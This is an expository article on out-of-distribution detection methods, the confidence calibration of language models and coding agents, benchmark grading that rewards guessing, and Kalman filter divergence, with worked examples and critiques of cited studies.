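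A detector could instead try to measure novelty directly. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, used a type of network whose calculation for a given input reduces to a single linear function. If the weights of that function line up poorly with the input, much of the input is left unexplained and the novelty score rises. Adding this score to one based on distance from familiar features reduced missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult benchmarks. With classes from CIFAR-10 as normal and their closest counterparts in CIFAR-100 as anomalies, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.911, compared with 0.894 for the best earlier method. On photographs of manufacturing defects, its AUROC was 0.893, well below the 0.991 of a method designed to compare small patches of an image.

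### Features with small weights

The familiarity hypothesis does not specify whether the network fails to represent new features or represents them but ignores them. The attenuation hypothesis of Rabinowitz and colleagues concerns features that the network represents but gives little weight. Training gives each class small weights on features that mainly help to identify other classes. This improves accuracy on the known classes but also suppresses unusual values that could reveal an unfamiliar input.

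Suppose the weights for "dog" are 2 on a fur feature and 0.01 on a metal feature. A dog with feature values of 3 and 0 gets a logit of 6. An aeroplane painted with a furry texture, with values of 3 and 50, gets 6.5. The aeroplane's logit is slightly higher than the dog's, although their feature vectors point in very different directions.

Rabinowitz and colleagues found a similar pattern for one ImageNet class in a large network called Hiera-H. The average logit was 8.96 for forty familiar images and 8.14 for the unfamiliar images that the network most confidently put in that class. The scores from their method, COSTARR, were proportionally much further apart, at 0.65 and 0.37.

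COSTARR joins the raw features F to the weighted features H, where each entry of H is a feature multiplied by its weight for the predicted class. It compares this combined vector C with its average μ over correctly classified training images of that class:

S(x) = λ × ½ × (1 + cos(C, μ))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and λ is the largest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

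The researchers tested the hypothesis by removing parts of the score. The table shows results on NINCO, a set of unfamiliar images chosen to avoid overlap with ImageNet. An accepted familiar image counts as a success only if the predicted label is also correct.

| Network | Weighted features only | Raw features only | Both | Both, with logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.365 | 0.681 | 0.690 | 0.699 |
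| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.775 | 0.782 |
| Hiera-H | 0.807 | 0.809 | 0.809 | 0.812 |

Rabinowitz and colleagues take these results as strong evidence for their hypothesis. The evidence looks much weaker for the two newer networks. If small weights suppressed a lot of useful information in those networks, raw features should clearly beat weighted ones, yet their advantage was at most 0.003 on any of the four test sets. The difference is large for ResNet-50, but the reduced versions of the score also used similarity to choose the label, so wrong labels may have caused part of that difference.

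The complete method is still effective. With a threshold set in advance on other data, its overall accuracy with Hiera-H and NINCO was 0.788, compared with 0.758 for the previous leading method, PostMax, and 0.744 for MSP. PostMax divides the largest logit by the length of the feature vector, on the grounds that unfamiliar images have longer vectors, but other researchers, including Dietterich and Guyer, have found that they have shorter ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent pattern, so they compare each image with the average for its own class.

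### Density models

A classifier learns only how to tell its classes apart. An alternative is to train a generative model, which learns how probable each input is, and to treat inputs with low probability density as unfamiliar. This method can fail. In 2018 and 2019, several groups, including Eric Nalisnick and colleagues, reported that deep generative models can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

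An atypical input can have a higher density than typical ones even when the density model is exactly right. Suppose each image has 3,072 independent values, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The image with the highest density is a uniform grey square, where every value is 0. Its density is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times that of a typical image. But almost every image drawn from the distribution lies about 55 units away from it, so an image close to uniform grey would almost never be drawn.

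An obvious correction is to look for typical inputs instead of likely ones. Li and colleagues point out that someone must then choose how to measure typicality. The grey square is very unusual when measured by its distance from the centre, but ordinary when measured by the average of its values.

They also have a more basic objection, which follows from Bayes' rule:

P(unfamiliar | x) / P(familiar | x) = [p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)] × [P(unfamiliar) / P(familiar)]

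A density model of the familiar data estimates only p(x | familiar). Judging whether an input came from the familiar data also requires knowing how likely that input would be under the unfamiliar source, and the model contains no information about that.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data from a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar data from one centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. The correct density model flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of about 0.855. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 assigns lower density to higher values, so it treats higher values as more unfamiliar. Its AUROC is about 0.921, the best possible for these data, because the unfamiliar values do tend to be higher.

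Experiments with real images gave similar results. Li and colleagues modelled the features of ImageNet pictures in the same way as the Mahalanobis detector. As they gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with a trivial one, the model fitted the familiar data less well but got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. A diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, failed badly on Textures but did reasonably well on iNaturalist.

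Density also depends on how finely a model divides its inputs into categories. Suppose half of the training pictures show 1,000 breeds of dog and the other half show ten breeds of cat, with all breeds equally common within each species. Each dog breed makes up 0.05% of the pictures and each cat breed 5%. A model of breeds would therefore assign any dog a likelihood 100 times lower than any cat, but this difference doesn't help to detect unfamiliar inputs such as pictures of aeroplanes.

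### Outlier exposure and larger models

Developers can also show the classifier some unfamiliar images during training. Outlier exposure adds a term to the loss that rewards equal probabilities for all K classes on these images:

loss = average of −ln p_y(x) over familiar images + α × average of −(1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ(x′) over outliers

With two classes, an outlier that gets probabilities of 98% and 2% adds 1.97α to the loss, while one that gets 50% for each adds only 0.69α.

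Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about a wide range of outlier images, has performed best on standard benchmarks but has done less well in larger tests. When Li and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 classifier, it improved detection of most sets of new classes but not of handwritten digits, probably because digits look so different from the photographs used as outliers. It also made the classifier less accurate on familiar test images, and reduced its accuracy by over 10% on altered or differently sourced pictures of the classes it knew.

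A "none of these" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but did poorly with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. The result gives some support to Kardan and Stanley's objection that a background class needs examples of everything else.

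Extra images seem to help more reliably when they have labels of their own. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on ten CIFAR-100 classes and another on the same ten plus 80 others. When they used only the logits of the original ten classes, the AUROC for detecting the remaining ten classes rose from 0.757 with the first network to 0.886 with the second. The additional classes presumably forced the network to learn features that the first ten did not require. All the images came from the same dataset, so the test does not show how well this would work for inputs less similar to the training data.

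Pre-training on large datasets has a similar effect. With maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, a small ResNet-18 accepted 83% of ImageNet-OOD images as familiar. The largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer pre-trained on images from across the internet, accepted 56%. Using the maximum logit instead of MSP reduced DINOv2's figure to 45%.

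Li and colleagues accept that scale helps, but improvement on ImageNet-OOD was slow. Even for the largest model, the oracle's AUROC was more than five points short of perfect, and the best practical detector did worse than the oracle. Some of the progress may also come from models having already seen the test classes. In a comparison of 54 models, detection of ImageNet-OOD improved sharply in those pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come, so these models had seen the images before the final stage of training, which excluded them.

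Combining scores does not solve the problem either. Adding normalised Mahalanobis and MSP scores helped some models on Textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two sets. Results also depend heavily on the benchmark. Rabinowitz and colleagues compared COSTARR with SCALE and NNGuide, which they had chosen because both did well on the OpenOOD leaderboard. When they counted both correct labels and correct rejections, plain MSP beat SCALE and NNGuide in most of their tests.

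Another proposal is to detect unfamiliar inputs by the model's epistemic uncertainty, measured, for example, by how much an ensemble of models disagrees. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty disappears as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their test with a three-class classifier, more training data did make detection worse. But their argument depends on familiar data eventually determining every part of the model, and Young's counterexample shows that this does not always happen. The objection therefore applies to particular models and approximations, not to epistemic uncertainty in general.

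### What familiar data alone can establish

No detector that learns only from familiar data can be guaranteed to catch every unfamiliar source. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of familiar images. Nothing in the training data rules out an unfamiliar source that produces only images the detector accepts, and the detector would miss all of them. A different detector might catch these images, but it would miss every image from some other unfamiliar source.

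In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that OOD detection is not learnable in several general settings and found conditions under which it is learnable. One obstacle is overlap between the distributions. In the example with normal distributions centred on 0 and 2, some values could easily have come from either, so no detector can exceed an AUROC of 0.921, even with complete knowledge of both distributions.

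Detectors can still be useful despite these limits. A hospital may know that its unfamiliar images will mostly be blurred scans or scans of the wrong body part, and it can collect examples of both. But the results mean that a high AUROC on one set of unfamiliar images is weak evidence of how well a detector will perform on a different set. The failure of selected feature directions to transfer also suggests this.

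The developer also has to decide which differences matter. Li and colleagues note that in many applications a model must handle images from another hospital, not just flag them as different. Designers often try to make a classifier's output insensitive to such changes, but the more they succeed, the less useful that output is for detecting that the hospital has changed.

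## How language models and agents judge their own chances of being right

A user can ask a language model how likely its answer is to be right, which a detector's score for an unfamiliar input does not measure. The model's estimate is useful if it is calibrated, or at least tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

### Three ways to read a language model's confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a softmax probability, just as an image classifier gives one to every class. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" and take the highest as the model's confidence.

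Token probabilities are harder to interpret for longer answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of five tokens at 90% each has a probability of about 59%. The model may also divide its probability between different wordings of the same answer. If it assigns 45% to "Paris" and 45% to "The city is Paris", neither figure alone shows that the total for Paris is 90%.

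Measuring agreement between samples avoids this problem. The researcher asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the answers have the same meaning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement suggests that the model was guessing, although any one of the dates would have looked like a known fact on its own.

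Agreement between a model's answers is less helpful when the model repeats the same mistake. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts it answered "2" or "3", although there is only one. If eight of the ten answers had been "2", measuring confidence by agreement would have given a wrong answer 80%.

The third method is to ask the model to state its chance of being right as a percentage. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) treats this as the true test of a model's self-assessment, because the model has to express its own uncertainty and an observer doesn't have to infer it. It is also the only one of the three methods that most chatbot users can easily apply.

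The percentages that language models give as their confidence often vary too little to be useful. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared stated confidence with token probabilities on 2,487 questions from American medical exams. Every model consistently stated a confidence above 80%, usually in multiples of five, whether its answer was right or wrong. Token probabilities were also high but varied more, and for every model they were significantly more likely to exceed 80% when the answer was right.

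High confidence scores were little help in telling GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones on a nursing exam. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, the model gave a score of 8 or more to 165 of its 166 right answers and to 67 of its 71 wrong ones. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was statistically significant, but accuracy was 71% on the high-scoring answers, compared with 70% overall.

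Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* gives two possible reasons why language models fail to express uncertainty. A model may not recognise that its answer is doubtful, or it may have learned in training to please people by sounding sure. The medical results suggest that a model's token probabilities contain some information about likely errors that is missing from the confidence percentage it states. This doesn't show that the model tends to please people, because it may never have learned to turn that information into a percentage.

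Confidence can also be informative when it is measured without asking the model to state it. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* asked models to choose between two versions of a research abstract, and measured confidence by the difference in how surprising the two versions were to the model. All the models were more accurate when this difference was larger. The paper calls them calibrated for this reason, but the trend is evidence only that confidence helps rank answers by their chance of being right, not that it matches that chance.

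### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people or automatic checks rate highly.

Pre-training encourages calibration because it minimises log loss. Suppose that, across many similar cases, a model gives 80% to the first of two possible continuations, but the first is correct only 60% of the time. Its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.8 − 0.4 ln 0.2 = 0.78. Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the loss to 0.67, the lowest possible for these cases. Kalai and colleagues generalise this argument by showing that if a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum. Their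 proof concerns the average over the whole source of text, so the small-sample effects described earlier can still produce over-confidence. These effects should matter less when there is a lot of text for each pattern.

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and others introduced a measure called P(IK), for "probability that I know", and found that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 used token probabilities on multiple-choice questions to show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards.

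Reinforcement learning can make calibration worse because it can reward right answers rather than accurate probabilities. Suppose a model's evidence gives answer A a 70% chance of being right and answer B a 30% chance. To minimise log loss, the model should give A a probability of 70%. If training instead gives one point for each right answer, a model that chooses A 70% of the time scores an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one that always chooses A scores 0.70. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still wrong in three cases out of ten. This could explain why GPT-4's calibration got worse after post-training, but there may have been other influences.

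A well-calibrated model can still make false statements. A pre-trained model with no information about someone's birthday may give each date a probability of about 1 in 365, which is perfectly calibrated. When it generates text, it still has to pick one date, and the reader sees a definite claim.

Kalai and colleagues proved a lower limit on such errors for arbitrary facts, meaning facts like birthdays that follow no pattern. The limit depends on the singleton rate sr, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With N training examples and at least |E| possible wrong answers to each question, the error rate satisfies, with 99% probability,

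error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where δ measures one form of miscalibration. Suppose there are 100 million examples about birthdays, 20% of them about a birthday that appears only once. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, so a model with δ = 0 will give false birthdays in at least 18% of its responses. Facts that appear once indicate how many others do not appear at all, and a calibrated model has to guess those.

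The limit does not apply to a model that abstains often enough to break the calibration condition. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never makes a false statement, but it would imitate the training text poorly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, therefore says that hallucinations (confident, plausible falsehoods) are not inevitable.

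Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but its effect depends on the examples. In 2024, Katie Kang and others found that after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), a model's answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers paired with unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data. This is similar to the drift towards a constant prediction in image classifiers. If the fine-tuning data include questions about birthdays that the model never learned in pre-training, and the answers are dates, the model learns to produce a plausible date whenever it has no information. If the answers are "I don't know", it learns to say that instead. Kalai and colleagues cite a related result, also from 2024, in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

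### How grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining problem to how benchmarks grade answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, so any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Their proposal is to tell the model a confidence threshold t, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Abstaining still scores zero. The expected score for answering becomes

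p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is zero when p(1 − t) = (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p = t. Answering therefore pays only when the chance of being right is above the threshold. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2 points for this threshold, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
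|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −2.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Suppose two models can answer the same 60 questions out of 100 correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others. One abstains on those 40, while the other guesses and gets ten of them right. If each correct answer earns one point and wrong answers aren't penalised, the model that guesses scores 70 and the one that abstains scores 60. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the model that guesses scores 70 − 90 = −20, while the one that abstains still scores 60.

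Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its grading guide an honest "I don't know" might score lower than a fair response containing a falsehood. They argue that adding specialised hallucination tests will not help much while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess can still earn points whenever the search finds nothing.

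Stating the threshold in the question also lets one model do best at every setting, by answering only when its chance of being right is above the threshold. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a cautious model will do best when the penalty is high and a bold one when it is low. A tester can check whether a model follows the stated threshold by comparing its accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking it to give its confidence as a percentage.

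This argument shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not how much of the over-confidence in actual models comes from benchmark grading. Developers may not train on benchmark scores, although they have reasons to choose training methods that raise them. The argument also explains guessing better than it explains inflated percentages. A model that guesses could add that it is only 25% sure without affecting its score under ordinary grading, and some training methods reward calibrated percentages directly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a journal version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in May 2026.

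Models differ greatly in how often they abstain. Live in the Future, a secondary source, lists 2026 results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. It was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so it answered about 37% wrongly and declined about 6%. A model with the same accuracy and a hallucination rate of 36% would have answered 15% wrongly and declined 28%. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, the two models would score 20 and 42 points per 100 questions. If only correct answers counted, both would score 57. These rates measure how willing models are to abstain, not how well calibrated their stated percentages are, and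 developers have released newer models since.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect in code models

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the finding, first published by Justin Kruger and David Dunning in 1999, that people who do badly at a task tend to overestimate their performance the most. One explanation is that judging work takes some of the same skills as doing it. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write incorrect sentences and fail to notice the mistakes.

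*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) looked for the same pattern in six language models, ranging from Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, to GPT-4o and o1, using multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. To measure absolute confidence, the study had each model rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. To measure relative confidence, each model was given pairs of questions and chose the one it was more confident of answering. A rating system like the one used for chess players then turned these choices into a score for each question.

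The study reports that weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 were more confident than their accuracy justified, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its accuracy. Models were also most over-confident in the programming languages where they did badly, typically rare ones such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. They were better calibrated or even under-confident in Python and JavaScript.

The paper's statistics do not support this conclusion well. Its main table reports a correlation of 0.775 between overestimation and actual performance. A positive correlation means that overestimation was greater where performance was better. The accompanying text says the same, and this contradicts the paper's main claim. The table also defines overestimation as absolute confidence minus relative confidence, which does not involve accuracy.

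The table gives identical figures for the comparison between languages and the comparison between models, including a p-value of about 0.00000002. With only six models, even a perfect ranking could not produce a p-value below about 0.003, so the figures for models are probably a copy of those for languages. For the rarity of a language, the study reports correlations of 0.68 to 0.80 between three popularity rankings and confidence itself, not the gap between confidence and accuracy.

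Another problem with relative confidence is that the study rescales the scores so that the question with the lowest score gets 0 and the one with the highest gets 1. A model that is sure of every answer could therefore receive the same scores as one that is unsure of every answer, if both rank the questions in the same order. The scores can show which languages a model is more confident about, but comparing their average with accuracy cannot show whether the model is over-confident.

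Critics of the Dunning-Kruger effect in humans argue that regression to the mean can produce it. Suppose that everyone in a group has an even chance on each of 20 questions and correctly expects to get ten right. About one person in eight will get seven or fewer through bad luck, and will appear to have overestimated themselves by at least three questions. About as many will get 13 or more and appear to have underestimated themselves. Sorting people by score then produces the Dunning-Kruger pattern, although everyone judged their own ability perfectly.

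Luck of this kind can explain only a small part of the differences between programming languages. The study used 1,000 questions for 25 of the 37 languages, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points at 50% accuracy. The standard error is larger for rare languages, such as Ceylon, which had 90 questions and a standard error of about 5 points.

A related statistical objection is more serious. Let C be a model's average confidence in a language and A its accuracy. Across languages, the covariance between over-confidence and accuracy is

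Cov(C − A, A) = Cov(C, A) − Var(A)

This is negative whenever confidence changes by less than one point, on average, for each point of accuracy. Suppose confidence falls by only two points for every ten-point fall in accuracy:

| Accuracy | Confidence | Over-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| 60% | 84% | 24 points |
| 30% | 78% | 48 points |

The pattern looks like the Dunning-Kruger effect, but the model's only problem in judging its answers is that its confidence is weakly linked to its accuracy. Stated confidence that hardly varies, as on the medical questions, would be enough to cause the pattern. The model is still over-confident, and a COBOL programmer who trusts the 78% will be wrong far more often than expected.

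A better test of the psychological explanation would compare AUROC between languages. If limited skill makes a model worse at recognising its own errors, confidence should separate right answers from wrong ones less well in COBOL than in Python. If confidence merely varies too little, the separation could be equally good in both. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* compares averages, so it cannot distinguish these cases. It leaves open whether the effect is statistical, and notes that several explanations for the human effect, such as a lack of incentive to assess oneself accurately, do not apply directly to language models.

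### Chatbots that rate their own performance

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reports more varied results than Carnegie Mellon University's July 2025 announcement of the study, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. According to the announcement, both people and chatbots were overconfident before a task, but only the people appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards.

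Cash and colleagues ran five experiments. The first two asked for predictions of American football results and Oscar winners. The other three asked participants to identify quick sketches, answer trivia questions and answer questions about life at an unnamed university. In these three, participants predicted how many answers they would get right and then estimated their score afterwards. Each entry in the table gives the average number of right answers, the prediction before the task and the estimate after it:

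| Participants | Sketches (out of 20) | Trivia (out of 22) | University (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 / 13.1 / 12.9 | 11.5 / 11.2 / 9.7 | 15.5 / 18.0 / 16.7 |
| ChatGPT | 12.5 / 13.2 / 16.1 | 13.8 / 17.1 / 17.2 | 16.3 / 22.7 / 22.9 |
| Gemini | 0.9 / 10.0 / 14.4 | 9.8 / 14.8 / 16.5 | 16.7 / 17.8 / 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 16.2 / 14.1 / 15.1 | 19.3 / 18.9 / 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 13.2 / 14.8 / 13.7 | 14.1 / 18.0 / 17.5 |

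Gemini identified fewer than one in 20 sketches, yet it then raised its estimate of how many it had got right from 10 to 14. ChatGPT also became more over-confident on that task. But Haiku lowered its estimates and became better calibrated on both tasks it took. Sonnet was under-confident in three of its four overall estimates, and its estimate improved after the trivia questions. People's estimates improved after the sketches, but after the trivia questions they estimated that they had got fewer than the 11 right answers expected by chance.

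In the sketch and trivia tasks, participants learned the right answers during a short practice round but received no feedback in the main round. Gemini therefore never learned that it had identified so few sketches, and it would be misleading to say that the chatbots ignored evidence of failure. Cash and colleagues suggest that people can judge their performance from their experience of a task, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that chatbots lack such cues. This explanation would fit the results for ChatGPT and Gemini but not those for Haiku.

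Gemini's confidence in individual sketches was more informative than its overall estimate, because it tended to be higher for the few sketches it got right. Its AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.79 for people and 0.76 for ChatGPT. Gemini's 95% confidence interval is wide (0.62 to 0.85) because only about 28 of its 600 answers were right. On the trivia questions, AUROC ranged from 0.48 for Haiku to 0.65 for Sonnet, with people at 0.50. On the university questions, every group was between 0.52 and 0.58.

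The chatbots' overall estimates were closer to the actual scores than people's were in 13 of 24 comparisons, equally close in four and further away in seven. Repeated conversations with one chatbot are not independent in the way that different people are, so the 30 or 100 conversations in each of these three experiments give less evidence than the same number of human participants. The results also cover only chatbots from late 2023 to March 2025.

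### Coding agents that predict their own success

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor. Its chance of success is harder to judge than the chance that a single answer is right, because one bad step can spoil the result. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents predict their own success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software.

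For each task, one agent wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code), and another agent based on the same model estimated the chance that the patch would pass the tests. The assessing agents made some estimates before the work began, using the task description and the existing code, and others after seeing the finished patch. In a variation of the post-patch review, the agent was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The assessing agents could read files but not run the code.

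| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before the work | Estimate after seeing the patch | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The average estimate was much too high in every case. A success rate of 35% on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance cannot explain a gap of 38 points. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed patches were at least 70%, while only 11% of the estimates for successful patches were below 30%.

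It is much less certain how well the estimates ranked the tasks. The next table gives the AUROC for separating successes from failures, with 95% confidence intervals where Kaddour and colleagues report them:

| Model | Before the work | After seeing the patch | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
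| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the work began than after seeing the patch, even though the later estimate used more information. None of the differences is statistically significant, and most of the intervals include 0.5. The intervals are wide because there were few successes, only 22 in Gemini's case.

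Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the agent from the difficulty of the task. In one example, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the assessing agent gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, which was not knowing the exact name of a setting in the underlying software. After seeing a neat patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. The suggestion applies to ranking and not to calibration in general, because with the patch visible, the average estimate rose only for GPT-5.2-Codex and fell for the other two models.

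Agents' estimates of their chances of success usually fell as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues asked for these estimates when the agent had completed 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. The average fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude, which ended up under-confident. The drop was little help in predicting which attempts would fail, because average confidence in successful and failed attempts differed by no more than five points throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful attempts than in failed ones. Gemini is a possible exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

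GPT-5.2-Codex became better calibrated as it worked, but no better at predicting which attempts would fail. Its over-confidence fell from 32 points to 12, while its AUROC was 0.53 at both the first and the last check. Its lower confidence estimates would have been almost no help in deciding which attempts to stop early.

Asking the agent to look for bugs reduced over-confidence by 13 to 15 points compared with an ordinary review, but raised the average cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a short patch that failed. The bug-seeking reviewer gave the same patch 25% after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the new data.

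The instruction appears to have lowered all of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by about the same amount, 11 points for successful patches and 12 for failed ones. A simple statistical correction of the ordinary estimates reduced the ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-seeking review. The correction did not improve the ranking of tasks, which can be poor even when the ECE is low. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for failed patches and 5 for successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. This suggests that looking for bugs gave these models some useful information, but the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

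A second opinion from another model would not have helped much before the work began. For 87% of tasks, the three models agreed on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. With the bug-seeking instructions, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

Favouritism towards a model's own work does not explain the over-confidence either. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's patches 51%. Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT-5.2-Codex's patches 91%. Both models were over-confident about both sets of patches.

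## How learners and filters give new evidence too little weight

An early error does little harm if later evidence corrects it. Bayes' rule updates the odds of a hypothesis by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a model has read a patient's scan as healthy, and a blood test then gives a result that is 20 times more likely in a sick patient. If the model gave illness a prior probability of 10%, the odds rise from 1:9 to 20:9, and the posterior is 69%. If the prior was 0.1%, the odds rise from 1:999 to 20:999, and the posterior is only 2%. The table continues the calculation for further independent tests with the same likelihood ratio:

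| Prior probability of illness | After one test | After two tests | After three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 17% | 80% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 29% | 89% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Evidence cannot change a prior of zero, and rounding can produce such a prior. In 32-bit arithmetic, the top probability of a two-class network rounds to exactly 1 once the gap between the logits reaches about 17. A program that then subtracts this from 1 to get the other probability gets zero.

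A posterior of 2% is correct if one such patient in a thousand is ill. If one in ten is ill, the model was over-confident that the patient was healthy, and its posterior is 67 percentage points too low even though it applied Bayes' rule correctly. The over-confident prior has the same effect as discounting the new evidence. A system can also underrate the evidence itself. With the correct prior of 10% but a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 20, its posterior is 18% instead of 69%.

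### Kalman filters and divergence

A Kalman filter applies Bayes' rule to a quantity such as the position of a vehicle. It stores an estimate x and a variance P, which is its stated uncertainty about that estimate. When a measurement z arrives with variance R, the filter calculates

K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = x + K(z − x)

new variance = (1 − K)P

The weight K on the measurement depends on the stated variance of the filter's own estimate. If that variance is 0.01 and the measurement variance is 1, K is about 0.0099, so a reading 10 units away moves the estimate by only about 0.1. If the true variance of the estimate is 1, K should be 0.5 and the same reading should move the estimate by 5.

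Over-confidence leads a system to discount new evidence only when the over-confidence is in its existing estimate. If an engineer instead sets the measurement variance to 0.01 when it is really 1, and the estimate's variance is 1, the gain K rises to 0.99 and the filter follows every noisy reading.

The variance formula does not contain the measurement z, so each reading lowers the stated variance by the same amount whether or not it agrees with the estimate. Suppose a filter assumes its target is stationary and starts with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 1. If each reading also has a variance of 1, the stated variance after n readings is 1/(n + 1), which reaches 0.01 after 99 readings. But suppose the target moved one unit before each reading. It is now at 99, while the estimate, the average of the starting value and all the readings, is about 49.5. The estimate is off by about 49.5 units,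 although the stated standard deviation is 0.1. The error grows by another half unit with each reading, a failure engineers call filter divergence.

The usual remedy is process noise, an extra variance Q that the engineer adds before each reading to allow for movement that the model leaves out. With Q = 0.5, the variance before each reading settles at 1 and K at 0.5. The estimate then stays about one unit behind the moving target. But if the target stands still, the added variance makes the estimate noisier, with a standard deviation of about 0.58 however long the filter runs.

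### Rejecting surprising readings

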